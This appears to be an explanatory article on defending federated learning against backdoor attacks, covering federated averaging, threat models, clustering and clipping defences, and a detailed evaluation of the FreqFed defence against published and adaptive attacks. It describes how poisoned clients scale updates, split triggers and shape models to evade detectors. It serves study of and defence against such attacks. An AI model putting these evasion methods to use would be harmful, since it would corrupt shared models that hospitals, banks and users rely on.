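# Defending federated learning against backdoors: inspecting parameters, adding noise and testing outputs

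## How a poisoned client plants a backdoor, and what a defence can inspect

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate clients, such as phones, banks or hospitals, never hand over. A coordinating server sends each client a copy of the model, each client trains its copy on its own data, and the server merges the results. Google researchers named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) and proposed it for material like photos and typed messages, which is useful for training but which people have good reason not to upload. By 2021, Google was using it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction, according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues,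 2021).

The server never sees the clients' training data, so it cannot check it. A client can therefore use doctored data to give the shared model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries the attacker's trigger. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, give the example of a street-sign detector that works well but labels a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. Testing the detector on ordinary street signs would not reveal the backdoor.

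Defences can use only the parameters of the models that clients return to the server and the server's ability to run those models. Some look for unusual values among the parameters. Some run the models on chosen inputs and examine the outputs, and others add random noise to the parameters to try to disable the backdoor.

### One round of federated averaging

Training goes in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server holds the global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. It picks some clients at random and sends them the list. Client *k* trains on its own data for a few passes and returns its local model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

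$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client *k*, and $n$ is the total over the chosen clients, so a client with twice the data has twice the weight. This method is called federated averaging, or FedAvg.

It is often handier to work with the update, the change that a client makes to the parameters: $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Many backdoor studies also drop the weights and count all *m* chosen clients equally:

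$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Delta_k$$

The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the global model moves each round. At $\eta = 1$, it moves to the plain average. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, explains that the server weights clients equally because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence.

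If nine honest clients send an update of 0.1 for a single parameter and a tenth, poisoned client sends 1.0, the average is (9 × 0.1 + 1.0) / 10 = 0.19, nearly double the 0.1 it would be without the tenth client. If the server weighted updates by dataset size and the tenth client claimed nine times as much data as each of the others, the average would be 0.55.

A real model has millions of parameters, and the same arithmetic applies to each of them. The example also shows that averaging gives some protection even without an added defence. The tenth client's target was 1.0, but the average was only 0.19, and honest clients' training in later rounds will weaken what is left.

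### What the attacker wants and controls

Some poisoning attacks are untargeted, meaning they aim to disrupt the model by making it worse on all inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes that ordinary performance metrics usually expose such attacks, because accuracy falls a long way. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less sure, because a fall in accuracy to 82% would go unnoticed if nobody knew that 85% was possible. An attacker planting a backdoor needs accuracy to stay high, since a model that works badly may never go into service. Some backdoor triggers are artificial, such as a patch of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. Others are semantic, meaning they are features of ordinary inputs, such as the colour of a car, so the attacker need not alter the input.

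An attacker can pursue either goal in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker adds triggers to training examples or changes their labels, and the client trains on them as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or the returned update itself. Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom, because an honestly computed update has to be one that some data could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*, *y*), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No dataset can produce a gradient of 5 for this function, but an attacker who edits the update can insert that value. Model poisoning also requires more access, since the attacker must break into the device rather than just feed it bad examples.

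*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) mainly showed how much that freedom helps an attacker. In its image experiments, 100 clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and the server drew ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with some unusual feature, such as green paint, as birds. Poisoning data alone did not implant the backdoor if the server drew the malicious client only once. If the attacker also enlarged the update so that it would survive averaging, one client in one round was enough for the model to reach almost 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. Accuracy on ordinary images did not drop, and the backdoor faded only gradually. With repeated participation, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as a data poisoner controlling 20%.

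Bagdasaryan and colleagues then built what later work calls an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Their malicious models got past detectors that compared each submitted model with the global one. These results are old, and the server in the main experiments had no defence beyond averaging, but they shaped most later work, which usually assumes that the attacker has complete control of a few clients.

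The usual threat model today resembles the one in *BackFed*. The attacker controls 10% of the clients, can make them collude, and decides everything about how they train, but doesn't see other clients' data or control the server. The server is honest and can read every update, but has no clean data of its own for testing. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten drawn per round, a round contains one malicious client on average, as in the worked example, though about a third of rounds contain none.

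An attacker probably couldn't control 10% of the clients in a large consumer system. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that some attack papers assume a quarter of clients are compromised, which for Gboard, with roughly one billion installations, would mean 250 million phones. They put the practical ceiling at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. However, their argument concerns untargeted attacks on fleets of devices, and in a consortium of ten hospitals, a single malicious member makes up 10% of the clients.

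Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reran six backdoor attacks with 1% to 10% malicious clients, random client selection, uneven data and unreliable devices. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong in idealised tests became erratic, especially on tabular data. On Purchase100, a shopping dataset, one attack achieved a high success rate only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which any operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text, so the threat is real but less consistent than the early papers suggest. Of the fourteen federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, eleven offered no defence against poisoning.

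An attacker who controls several clients can also split the trigger among them. In the standard version, four clients each train on one piece of a pixel pattern, and the merged model responds to the whole pattern even though no client's data contained it. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, attribute most of the reported advantage to the extra attackers rather than the splitting.

### Why honest clients look like outliers

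The attacker is easy to find in the worked example because nine clients sent 0.1 and one sent 1.0, so any rule for discarding outliers will remove the attacker's value. Real clients send more varied values because their data differ.

Clients' data are non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed") when each client's examples are not, in effect, a random sample from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of federated learning, because what one person types or photographs is not representative of what everybody does. Hospital data are also non-IID. Chen and colleagues note that patients with different diseases choose different hospitals, so both the mix of diagnoses and the look of the records vary from site to site. Researchers simulate this by dividing a dataset's classes unevenly among clients, using a Dirichlet distribution whose parameter α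 sets the skew (a smaller α gives each client a more uneven class mix). Dao and colleagues use α = 0.5 and list other papers that use values from 0.2 to 0.9, which is one reason published results are hard to compare.

Suppose the nine honest clients now have skewed data and send −0.7, −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is still 0.1, and the attacker's 1.0 still moves the overall average to 0.19, but 1.0 is now close to an honest value of 0.9. A server that discards the value farthest from the average will remove the honest client at −0.7 and keep the attacker. This strengthens the attack, because the average of the remaining nine values rises to 0.29.

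The central difficulty for every filter is that an honest client with rare data and a malicious client both send updates unlike the rest. The rare data may be what the federation was set up to capture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that the server should by design accept local models that are inaccurate and far from the global one. Recent papers still describe the problem. *GShield* (2025), a defence against data poisoning, starts from the observation that honest updates vary widely when data is non-IID. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) describe skewed data as something that poisoners can exploit and conventional defences handle poorly.

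A filter can wrongly flag many honest participants even when there is no attacker. *PoCQ* (2026) proposes a defence for federated learning without a central server and compares it with two rival systems, LBFL and VBFL, in a test where every participant is honest. On non-IID data, LBFL wrongly flagged participants 81% of the time, against 0.5% for PoCQ. Skewed data doesn't fully explain these errors, since LBFL's rate was still 50% on IID data, and VBFL's was higher on IID data (40%) than on non-IID data (10%). Excluding an honest hospital also removes its data from training.

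Replacing the average with a more robust rule does not avoid the problem. A rule called Krum measures the distances between updates and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and non-IID data, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging and 46.9% for Krum. A variant of Krum that keeps several updates reaches 86.2%, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how many updates the server discards.

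### What the server can examine

Defences can be sorted first by whether they use static or dynamic inspection. Static inspection examines parameters or updates without running the model. The server might measure each update's length or direction, or check which updates resemble one another. It might also transform the updates first. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), FreqFed converts updates into frequency components using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves, and then clusters those components. Static inspection usually takes little computation and needs no test data. Its weakness is that parameters don't directly show a backdoor's behaviour, such as classifying green cars as birds, so the defender has to assume that planting a backdoor leaves some numerical trace that honest clients' skewed data does not.

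Dynamic inspection runs the model on chosen inputs, sometimes after adding noise, and examines what it computes. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), for example, feeds the same inputs to every local model and compares their internal representations. Its illustrations show the models of six honest clients clustered tightly together, with those of four malicious clients scattered around them. Dynamic inspection gets closer to the backdoor's behaviour, but the server doesn't know the trigger, and a good backdoor changes very little on inputs without it. Someone also has to supply the inputs, which is a problem because federated learning is designed so that the server has no data.

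Defences also differ in which model they inspect. If the server inspects each local model, it can compare clients with one another and drop a bad update before it does harm. However, the server must see individual updates to do this, and secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only their combination, is designed to prevent that. Inspecting the global model doesn't require access to individual updates, but the defender can't compare clients. Because the global model mixes everyone's contributions, finding a backdoor in it doesn't reveal which client put it there. The defender may still be able to repair the model or go back to an earlier version.

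These are working labels, and papers do not use them consistently. *SafeSplit* (2025), a defence for a related method in which clients and server each train part of one network, pairs a "static" analysis with a "dynamic" one. Its dynamic part tracks how the server's parameters rotate during training, which is static inspection in the sense used here. Other classifications group defences in ways that don't follow either distinction. Dao and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the client, before the server combines the updates, while it combines them, or afterwards. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) separates filtering, which excludes suspicious clients, from robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that outliers affect less, such as the median. Many defences combine several of these approaches. FLAME, for instance, filters local models,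 then clips those that remain and adds noise to the result.

### Basic tools

Most defences draw on the same few techniques. One is **cosine distance**, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for updates that point the same way, 1 for updates at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so an update and a copy of it multiplied by a hundred have a cosine distance of 0. A server that checks only direction will therefore miss an attacker whose update is unusual only in its size.

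**HDBSCAN** is a clustering algorithm that groups points lying densely together and can leave stragglers out of every group. The user doesn't have to specify the number of groups in advance, which is useful when the number of attackers is unknown and may be zero. The defender, not the algorithm, decides that the largest group is the honest one, and this is safe only while honest clients are in the majority and resemble one another more than they resemble the attackers.

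**Clipping** limits the length of updates. The server sets a limit τ and multiplies any longer update Δ by τ/‖Δ‖, which shrinks it to the limit without changing its direction. In the first worked example, a limit of 0.2 cuts the attacker's update from 1.0 to 0.2 and lowers the average from 0.19 to 0.11. In the skewed example, the same limit also shrinks five of the nine honest updates, and the average ends at 0.05, half of what the honest clients would have averaged on their own. A server can also clip the global model.

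**Gaussian noise** consists of random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, that the server adds to the parameters. The standard deviation σ sets their typical size. Defenders hope that the backdoor depends on finely tuned values that noise will disturb, while the main task survives because most clients keep reinforcing it. Too much noise damages the main task as well. NIST judges that clipping and privacy-style noise mitigate model poisoning to some extent but do not stop it completely, and that they usually reduce accuracy.

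### How to read the scores

Two numbers describe the trained model. The **attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's chosen output; some papers call it backdoor accuracy. A careful evaluation leaves out inputs that already belong to the chosen class, as Lian and colleagues do in their definition. Otherwise a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a ten-class dataset just by classifying those inputs correctly. **Main-task accuracy** is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Both numbers are needed to judge a defence, because a defence can bring attack success to zero by ruining the model. Both can vary a lot between rounds, so Chen and colleagues average them over the last tenth of training instead of relying on the final round.

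Two more measures apply to defences that flag individual updates. **Precision** is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and **recall** is the share of malicious updates that the defence flags. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates are malicious and a filter flags 20, of which 8 are malicious. Recall is 80%, precision is 40%, and the filter has excluded 12 honest clients' updates from that round. On non-IID data, averaged over five untargeted attacks, LBFL had a recall of 58% and a precision of 18%, while *PoCQ* had a recall of 39% and a precision of 58%.

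Precision also depends on how common attackers are. If 1% of clients are malicious, a filter that catches all of them but wrongly flags one honest client in ten will discard about ten honest updates for each malicious one. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider malicious shares of up to 0.1% practical for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. At those limits, the same filter would discard about a hundred honest updates for each malicious one under data poisoning and about a thousand under model poisoning.

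## FreqFed: filtering updates by their low-frequency DCT coefficients

FreqFed is a static defence in which the server applies the DCT to each client's local model, discards the high frequencies, and averages only the models from the largest group of clients whose remaining values are similar. Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *FreqFed* and presented it at the NDSS security conference in 2024. They argued that attackers can shape their weights to look normal on the measures other defences use, such as length and angle, and that frequencies would be harder to manipulate.

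In the original paper's experiments, FreqFed reduced attack success to the level seen in an unattacked model. But when other researchers tested it in 2025 against attacks lasting hundreds of rounds, most of the backdoors survived.

### The discrete cosine transform

The DCT turns a list of *N* numbers into *N* coefficients. Each coefficient gives the amount of one cosine wave, and adding up the waves in those amounts rebuilds the list exactly. The first wave is flat, so its coefficient is proportional to the list's average. Each later wave rises and falls faster than the one before. Low-frequency coefficients therefore capture gradual changes along the list, while high-frequency ones capture jumps between neighbouring numbers.

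For a list $x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{N-1}$, the standard formula is:

$$X_k = a_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\left(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2N}\right)$$

Here $a_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$, and $a_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ for every other *k*. These factors make the transform orthonormal, meaning each wave has length 1 and is at right angles to the others.

The DCT turns the flat list (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). If the last number rises to 3, the DCT turns the new list, (1, 1, 1, 3), into about (3, −1.31, 1, −0.54). The first coefficient grows because the average does, and the other three waves combine to produce the jump at the end.

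For a grid of numbers, the DCT applies the same formula to every row and then to every column of the result. Each coefficient has two indices, one for the frequency down the grid and one for the frequency across it. The lowest frequencies are in the top-left corner.

Engineers often use the DCT for compression. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a few low-frequency coefficients hold nearly all of the image's energy (the sum of the squared values). *High-Energy Concentration for Federated Learning in Frequency Domain* (2025) describes a system whose clients transform their data and keep only a small square of low-frequency coefficients, which saves storage and communication. FreqFed instead transforms the model's weights, and neighbouring weights aren't necessarily similar.

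### A round of FreqFed

Each round has six steps:

1. The chosen clients return their local models.
2. The server treats each local model's weights as a square matrix and applies the DCT to it.
3. It numbers the rows and columns of the result from 0 and keeps a coefficient only if its row number plus its column number is at most half the matrix size, rounded down. The kept coefficients form one vector per client.
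4. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of these vectors.
5. It runs HDBSCAN on the distances to sort the clients into groups.
6. It averages the local models of the clients in the largest group, with equal weights, to make the new global model.

For a 4 by 4 matrix, half the size is 2. The server keeps three coefficients from the first row, two from the second and one from the third, or 6 of 16. The share is smaller for larger matrices: for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the server keeps 125,751 of the million coefficients, about an eighth.

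The server uses the frequencies only to decide which clients to accept. It excludes every client outside the largest group from the round, including any that HDBSCAN leaves ungrouped. In step 6, it averages the accepted clients' complete local models, including their high frequencies. FreqFed doesn't clip these models or add noise to them, so a malicious model in the largest group has the same weight in the average as an honest one.

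FreqFed's algorithm transforms complete local models rather than the changes that clients made, although Fereidooni and colleagues often refer to "model updates". All the local models in a round start from the same global model, so they point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the global model has length 100 and two clients add updates of length 1, at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine distance between the updates is 1, but the distance between the resulting local models is only about 0.0001. HDBSCAN can still find groups at such small distances because it looks for regions that are denser than their surroundings, but the distances are not directly comparable with those of a defence that clusters updates.

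Fereidooni and colleagues don't explain how the server turns a neural network's layers, which have different shapes, into a square matrix. The arrangement affects which weights are neighbours, and so which patterns count as low-frequency.

### What the transform can change

The full DCT preserves the angle between two lists of weights, so it can't reveal a difference in direction that isn't already present in the raw weights. In the four-number example, the cosine of the angle between (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 3) is 6 / (2 × √12), or about 0.866, so their cosine distance is 0.134. The transformed lists, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (3, −1.31, 1, −0.54), give the same calculation and the same distance.

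This holds for any two vectors. An orthonormal transform multiplies each vector by a matrix *C* for which $C^{\top}C$ is the identity matrix, so

$$(Cx)\cdot(Cy) = x^{\top}C^{\top}C\,y = x \cdot y$$

Lengths and angles therefore stay the same, as they do in a rotation. If the server kept all the coefficients, HDBSCAN would receive the same distances as from the raw weights and form the same groups. Any benefit of FreqFed over ordinary clustering by cosine distance must come from dropping coefficients.

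Dropping coefficients can make two models look more alike or less alike. If the server keeps only the first two coefficients in the example, it compares (2, 0) with (3, −1.31), and the distance falls from 0.134 to 0.083 because part of the difference between the lists was in the discarded waves. For two models with coefficients (1, 1, 0, 4) and (1, −1, 0, 4), the distance rises instead. Their cosine distance is 0.11 with all four coefficients, because the large fourth coefficient is the same in both, and 1 with only the first two, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles.

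FreqFed's filter should help if malicious models differ from honest ones mainly at low frequencies, while honest models differ from one another mainly at high frequencies. If the reverse is true, the filter will discard most of what distinguishes malicious models from honest ones.

FreqFed's published DCT formula multiplies the first row and column of coefficients by √(2/*MN*) for an *M* by *N* matrix and leaves the rest unscaled, so it is not the orthonormal version. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix the factor is about 0.0014, which would nearly erase the first row and column, including the coefficient for the average. This scaling would also change the cosine distances, even before the server dropped any coefficients. The formula may just be a misprint.

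### Do backdoors appear at low frequencies?

Fereidooni and colleagues expect a backdoor to show up at low frequencies because it forces the model to learn an artificial link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output. They reason that this link adds a pattern to the weights that honest training would not produce, and that the pattern shifts the weights' energy towards certain frequencies. They give two reasons for looking at the low frequencies.

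The first is that most of the energy in a model's weights lies in low-frequency coefficients. Anusuya and Renuka (2026), in *An Approach Utilizing Frequency Analysis to Counteract Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, start from a similar premise, that a few core frequency components contain enough information about the weights to filter out malicious updates. However, a coefficient helps detection only to the extent that it differs between honest and malicious models, so one that is large but nearly identical in every model helps little.

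Weights may not always concentrate their energy in the low frequencies. The list (1, 1, 1, 3) has three quarters of its energy in the first coefficient because all its numbers are positive. If a layer starts with independent random weights centred on zero, the orthonormal DCT spreads their energy evenly across all frequencies on average. Training may then create smoother patterns, especially inside the small filters of image models, where neighbouring weights respond to neighbouring pixels. In most other parts of a network, neighbouring weights have no such relationship.

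FreqFed's second reason is that neural networks learn low frequencies first. But that finding is about how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, whereas FreqFed measures how quickly the weights change from one position in a matrix to the next. *ProtegoFed* cites earlier work which found that the mapping from a backdoor's trigger to its target also tends towards low frequencies, and that models learn it quickly. That mapping is also a function from inputs to outputs.

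How fast a model's output oscillates can be unrelated to the frequencies in the DCT of its weights. For example, if a model has one weight and computes sin(*wx*), raising *w* from 1 to 50 makes the output oscillate fifty times as fast. But the DCT of a single weight has only a zero-frequency coefficient, whatever the value of *w*.

A more basic problem is that the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Renumbering them, and moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it, changes the DCT but not what the network computes. Suppose the four numbers in the example belong to four neurons, and the neuron with the 3 moves from fourth place to second. The flat list stays the same, and the other becomes (1, 3, 1, 1), whose coefficients are about (3, 0.54, −1, −1.31). The full cosine distance between the lists is still 0.134, but the distance based on the first two coefficients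 is now 0.016, down from 0.083. A filter could therefore accept or reject the same client depending on how the neurons are numbered.

Comparisons between clients are still meaningful because all clients start each round from the same global model and use the same numbering. But for layers without a natural order, the low-frequency coefficients are close to an arbitrary selection of combinations of weights. Such selections often preserve angles approximately if enough coefficients remain. FreqFed might therefore work for roughly the same reason as clustering on the raw weights, and the choice of low frequencies might matter little.

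One could test this fairly simply by running the same clustering on the raw weights, on the high-frequency coefficients, and on a random selection of coefficients. Fereidooni and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and their experiments measure whether the defence works rather than why.

### The original experiments

Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed on nine datasets. MNIST, EMNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images, and PROTEINS, NCI1 and D&D contain graphs of molecules. The other three cover word prediction on Reddit posts, speaker verification from recorded speech, and intrusion detection on network traffic from household devices. They used EMNIST only in the tests of untargeted attacks. The models ranged from about 66,000 to 20 million parameters.

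In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 30% of clients were malicious and half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. A pixel-pattern attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 0% with FreqFed, as did a semantic attack designed to make the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. Main-task accuracy was about 92% in both cases, within 0.2 percentage points of its level without an attack.

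Three other attacks on CIFAR-10 ended close to the rate that a clean model would show:

- Success for an attack using unusual, rarely seen images fell from 73.4% to 4.1%, against 4.2% when nobody attacked.
- With the trigger split among several clients, it fell from 93.8% to 0.4%, the same as without an attack.
- For 3DFed, an attack framework that adapts during training, it fell from 94.6% to 10.4%. The clean rate was 9.9%, because the test counted real ships as successes when the model correctly labelled them as ships.

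The other tasks gave similar results. On Reddit, the attacker wanted the model to suggest an advertiser's chosen word after a particular phrase. With a quarter of clients malicious, FreqFed cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. In the intrusion detection test, the backdoor hid traffic from the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and FreqFed reduced the share of the botnet's packets that went undetected from 98.5% to zero. FreqFed also stopped the attacks on speaker verification, though in the model-poisoning tests main-task accuracy was about a percentage point lower than without an attack.

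FreqFed reduced attack success to zero for all fifteen combinations of graph dataset and model, even with 49% of clients malicious. However, one of the models for NCI1, which has two classes, was only 51% accurate without any attack. A backdoor could hardly make such a model less useful, and its attack success rate is weak evidence of how well FreqFed would protect an accurate model.

The main CIFAR-10 tests also used data that was close to IID, at 0.9 on a scale where 1 means every client draws from all the classes and 0 means each client has a single class. In a separate series with one attack, Fereidooni and colleagues varied this value down to 0, and FreqFed still kept attack success at zero. This is impressive because honest models should differ a lot when each client has seen only one class. The evaluation reports attack success and main-task accuracy but not precision or recall, so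 we can't tell how many honest clients FreqFed excluded.

FreqFed stopped working once half the clients were malicious, because the largest group in step 6 could then be the attacker's. This limit applies to the clients in each round, so an attacker who controls a minority of all clients could occasionally control a majority of those the server draws.

#### Comparisons with other defences

Fereidooni and colleagues compared FreqFed with nine existing defences against a backdoor attack in which a quarter of clients were malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the attack, which trains malicious models to resemble honest ones and then scales them up. Among the defences, FoolsGold gives less weight to clients with unusually similar updates, and DeepSight examines how models respond to random inputs, among other things. The table below shows some of the results. Each cell gives attack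 success followed by main-task accuracy, both in per cent.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.6 | – / 86.6 | – / 96.7 |
| No defence | 100 / 22.6 | 100 / 56.0 | 100 / 85.4 |
| Krum | 100 / 21.3 | 100 / 23.9 | 100 / 91.0 |
| Median | 0 / 22.1 | 0 / 45.1 | 100 / 89.6 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 0 / 77.6 | 0 / 95.7 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.5 | 0 / 85.6 | 0 / 96.1 |
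| DeepSight | 0 / 22.6 | 0 / 83.9 | 0 / 96.5 |
| FreqFed | 0 / 22.6 | 0 / 86.5 | 0 / 96.5 |

Fereidooni and colleagues found that FreqFed, FoolsGold, FLAME and DeepSight all reduced attack success to 0% on all three datasets. Yet they describe FreqFed as the only defence that was effective on all three, which is wrong if "effective" means stopping the backdoor. FreqFed's advantage was in main-task accuracy, and it was mostly small. It beat FLAME by 0.9 points and DeepSight by 2.6 on CIFAR-10, and tied with DeepSight on the other two datasets.

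The differences were much larger for untargeted attacks, with 49% of clients malicious and moderately skewed data. When the attacker randomly changed the labels in the training data, FreqFed kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 77.1%, compared with 77.3% without an attack. FLAME came second with 65.4%, and accuracy without a defence was 35.8%. The gap was wider on MNIST, where FreqFed achieved 97.8% and the next best defence, DeepSight, achieved 64.5%. A more sophisticated attack, designed to do as much damage as possible while staying close to honest models, had similar results.

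These comparisons are the most favourable to FreqFed, but they involve a different problem from backdoors, and FLAME and DeepSight were designed to stop backdoors. The 49% share is also just below the level at which FreqFed itself would fail.

The comparison with FLAME is also the closest the evaluation comes to testing the DCT. Like FreqFed, FLAME clusters local models by cosine distance, but it doesn't transform them first. It also clips models and adds noise, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap of nearly 12 points on CIFAR-10 comes from dropping the high frequencies.

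### Tests with adaptive attackers

An attacker who knows that the server uses FreqFed might try to make malicious models resemble honest clients' models at low frequencies. Fereidooni and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for low-frequency differences to the malicious clients' training. In one version the attacker knew the honest clients' models, and in a more realistic one the attacker had to approximate them. The attacks had success rates of 94% to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without a defence, and 0% in every case with FreqFed.

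That is encouraging, but the published results use only one balance between implanting the backdoor and avoiding detection, and an attacker could try many. Fereidooni and colleagues also tested a published attack that adjusts this kind of balance automatically. They report 0% success with up to 49% of clients malicious, whether or not the attacker knew about the defence.

The FreqFed paper next considers an attacker who hides the backdoor in the high frequencies, which FreqFed ignores. This looks like the design's obvious weakness. Attack success was 0% with FreqFed, but it was also 0% without any defence. The attempt didn't produce a working backdoor, so the test shows little about whether FreqFed would detect one.

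Fereidooni and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't implant a backdoor without changing the low frequencies. Their experiment gives some support to this, but the method repeatedly overwrote part of the malicious model during training, which may have destroyed the backdoor regardless of which part it overwrote. The procedure evidently damaged more than the backdoor, because main-task accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.8% to 83.9% with no defence in place. An attacker with a better method might get a different result.

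Another test used triggers that change particular frequencies in the image. FreqFed filters updates by the frequencies of the weights, so the attack targeted its filter less directly than it might seem. FreqFed reduced the attack's success rate from between 91% and 98% to zero.

The last of these tests targeted the clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, which favours dense groups. Malicious clients might coordinate to submit nearly identical models, hoping that the honest models would split into several smaller groups. Fereidooni and colleagues gave the attacker favourable conditions, with 10% to 49% of clients malicious and each honest client holding data from a single class. Attack success was again 0%. The honest models still formed one group, perhaps because they were all learning parts of the same task while the malicious models were learning something new.

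### Independent tests

FreqFed did much worse in later tests. In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) compared FreqFed and several other defences with their own, which tries to make the global model resistant to backdoors before the server sends it out. They split the data moderately unevenly among 100 clients and drew ten clients per round. In the basic tests, one of the ten was malicious in every round. The attack on CIFAR-10 began at round 430 and usually lasted 600 rounds.

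Across 14 combinations of backdoor and training method, attack success against FreqFed ranged from 27% to 97% and averaged 71%, compared with 77% for a baseline in which the server only clipped updates. In four combinations, including all three with semantic backdoors, the attack was more successful against FreqFed than against the baseline. FreqFed did better than FLAME in ten of the 14.

The results depended heavily on the number of attackers. The table below gives attack success on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The first three rows use Neurotoxin, which concentrates on parameters that honest clients rarely change, and the last uses a trigger split among the malicious clients.

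| Attack | Malicious share of each round | Clipping only | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10% | 79.5 | 72.3 |
| Neurotoxin | 20% | 87.1 | 50.9 |
| Neurotoxin | 40% | 89.0 | 12.9 |
| Split trigger | 40% | 96.8 | 92.0 |

FreqFed worked better against four Neurotoxin clients than against one, possibly because several similar malicious models form their own group, while a single one is more easily absorbed into the honest group. If so, FreqFed's original tests, many of which had a quarter or more of clients malicious, would have made detection look easier than it is against a small number of attackers.

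But FreqFed failed against the split trigger even with four malicious clients per round. At first it caught more than 90% of the malicious updates, but attack success still reached about 40% by round 600. The detection rate later fell below 80%, and attack success rose above 90%.

Dai and colleagues observed a similar process in another long-running attack, where FreqFed detected about 80% of malicious updates during the first 100 rounds and fewer after that. Missed updates change the global model, and every client starts from that model in the next round. Honest and malicious models therefore become harder to distinguish as the global model learns the backdoor. Even if FreqFed kept detecting 80% of malicious updates, it would miss about 120 over 600 rounds with one attacker in each, which can be enough for the attack to succeed.

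This may explain much of the disagreement with the original results. Fereidooni and colleagues plotted their results against the share of malicious clients, the share of poisoned data and the amount of skew, but not against time. For the split trigger, they reported that FreqFed reduced attack success from 93.8% to 0.4%. Lian and colleagues give another reason for caution about that figure. They found that when a model is trained on pieces of a trigger, the best single piece usually works almost as well as the whole trigger, with a median of 86% of its success. Testing only the full trigger can therefore miss how a split backdoor behaves.

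Performance also varied between models and datasets. In ResNet34, a larger image model, FreqFed stopped one semantic backdoor, but another type of backdoor succeeded 94% of the time. Attack success ranged from 20% to 87% on CIFAR-100. On EMNIST, it was 100% for two of three training methods and 38% for the third. FreqFed generally did better when the malicious updates differed more from the honest ones, as expected of a defence based on distances.

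FreqFed also reduced accuracy on the main task more than it had in the original experiments. With mildly skewed data, it was about as accurate as clipping alone. With heavily skewed data (a Dirichlet α of 0.2), it was 3 to 4 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 7 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. This is probably because FreqFed excluded honest clients with unusual data, although Dai and colleagues didn't report precision for these tests. FreqFed let many of the backdoors through in the same experiments, so the operator would have lost this accuracy for little protection.

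*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) presents an attack that builds up a backdoor gradually while keeping malicious models close to honest ones. The attack was meant to overcome a range of defensive techniques, including frequency transforms. In tests against ten defences, it could always insert a backdoor if it continued for enough rounds.

Neither study is neutral, because Dai and colleagues were promoting a competing defence and Neves a new attack. Neither had much reason to look for the best settings for existing defences. The results of Dai and colleagues are also inconsistent. For what appears to be the same attack on EMNIST, they report a success rate of 100% against FLAME in their summary but 10% in their full results. The figure for FreqFed is 100% in both places, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on any single number.

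Even so, the gap between the original results and those of Dai and colleagues is too large to be due to small errors. FreqFed can probably filter out conspicuous attacks by a sizeable minority of clients, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it against a patient attacker who takes part for hundreds of rounds.

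## ProtegoFed, ZORRO and TASER: the DCT applied to gradients, split learning and peer networks

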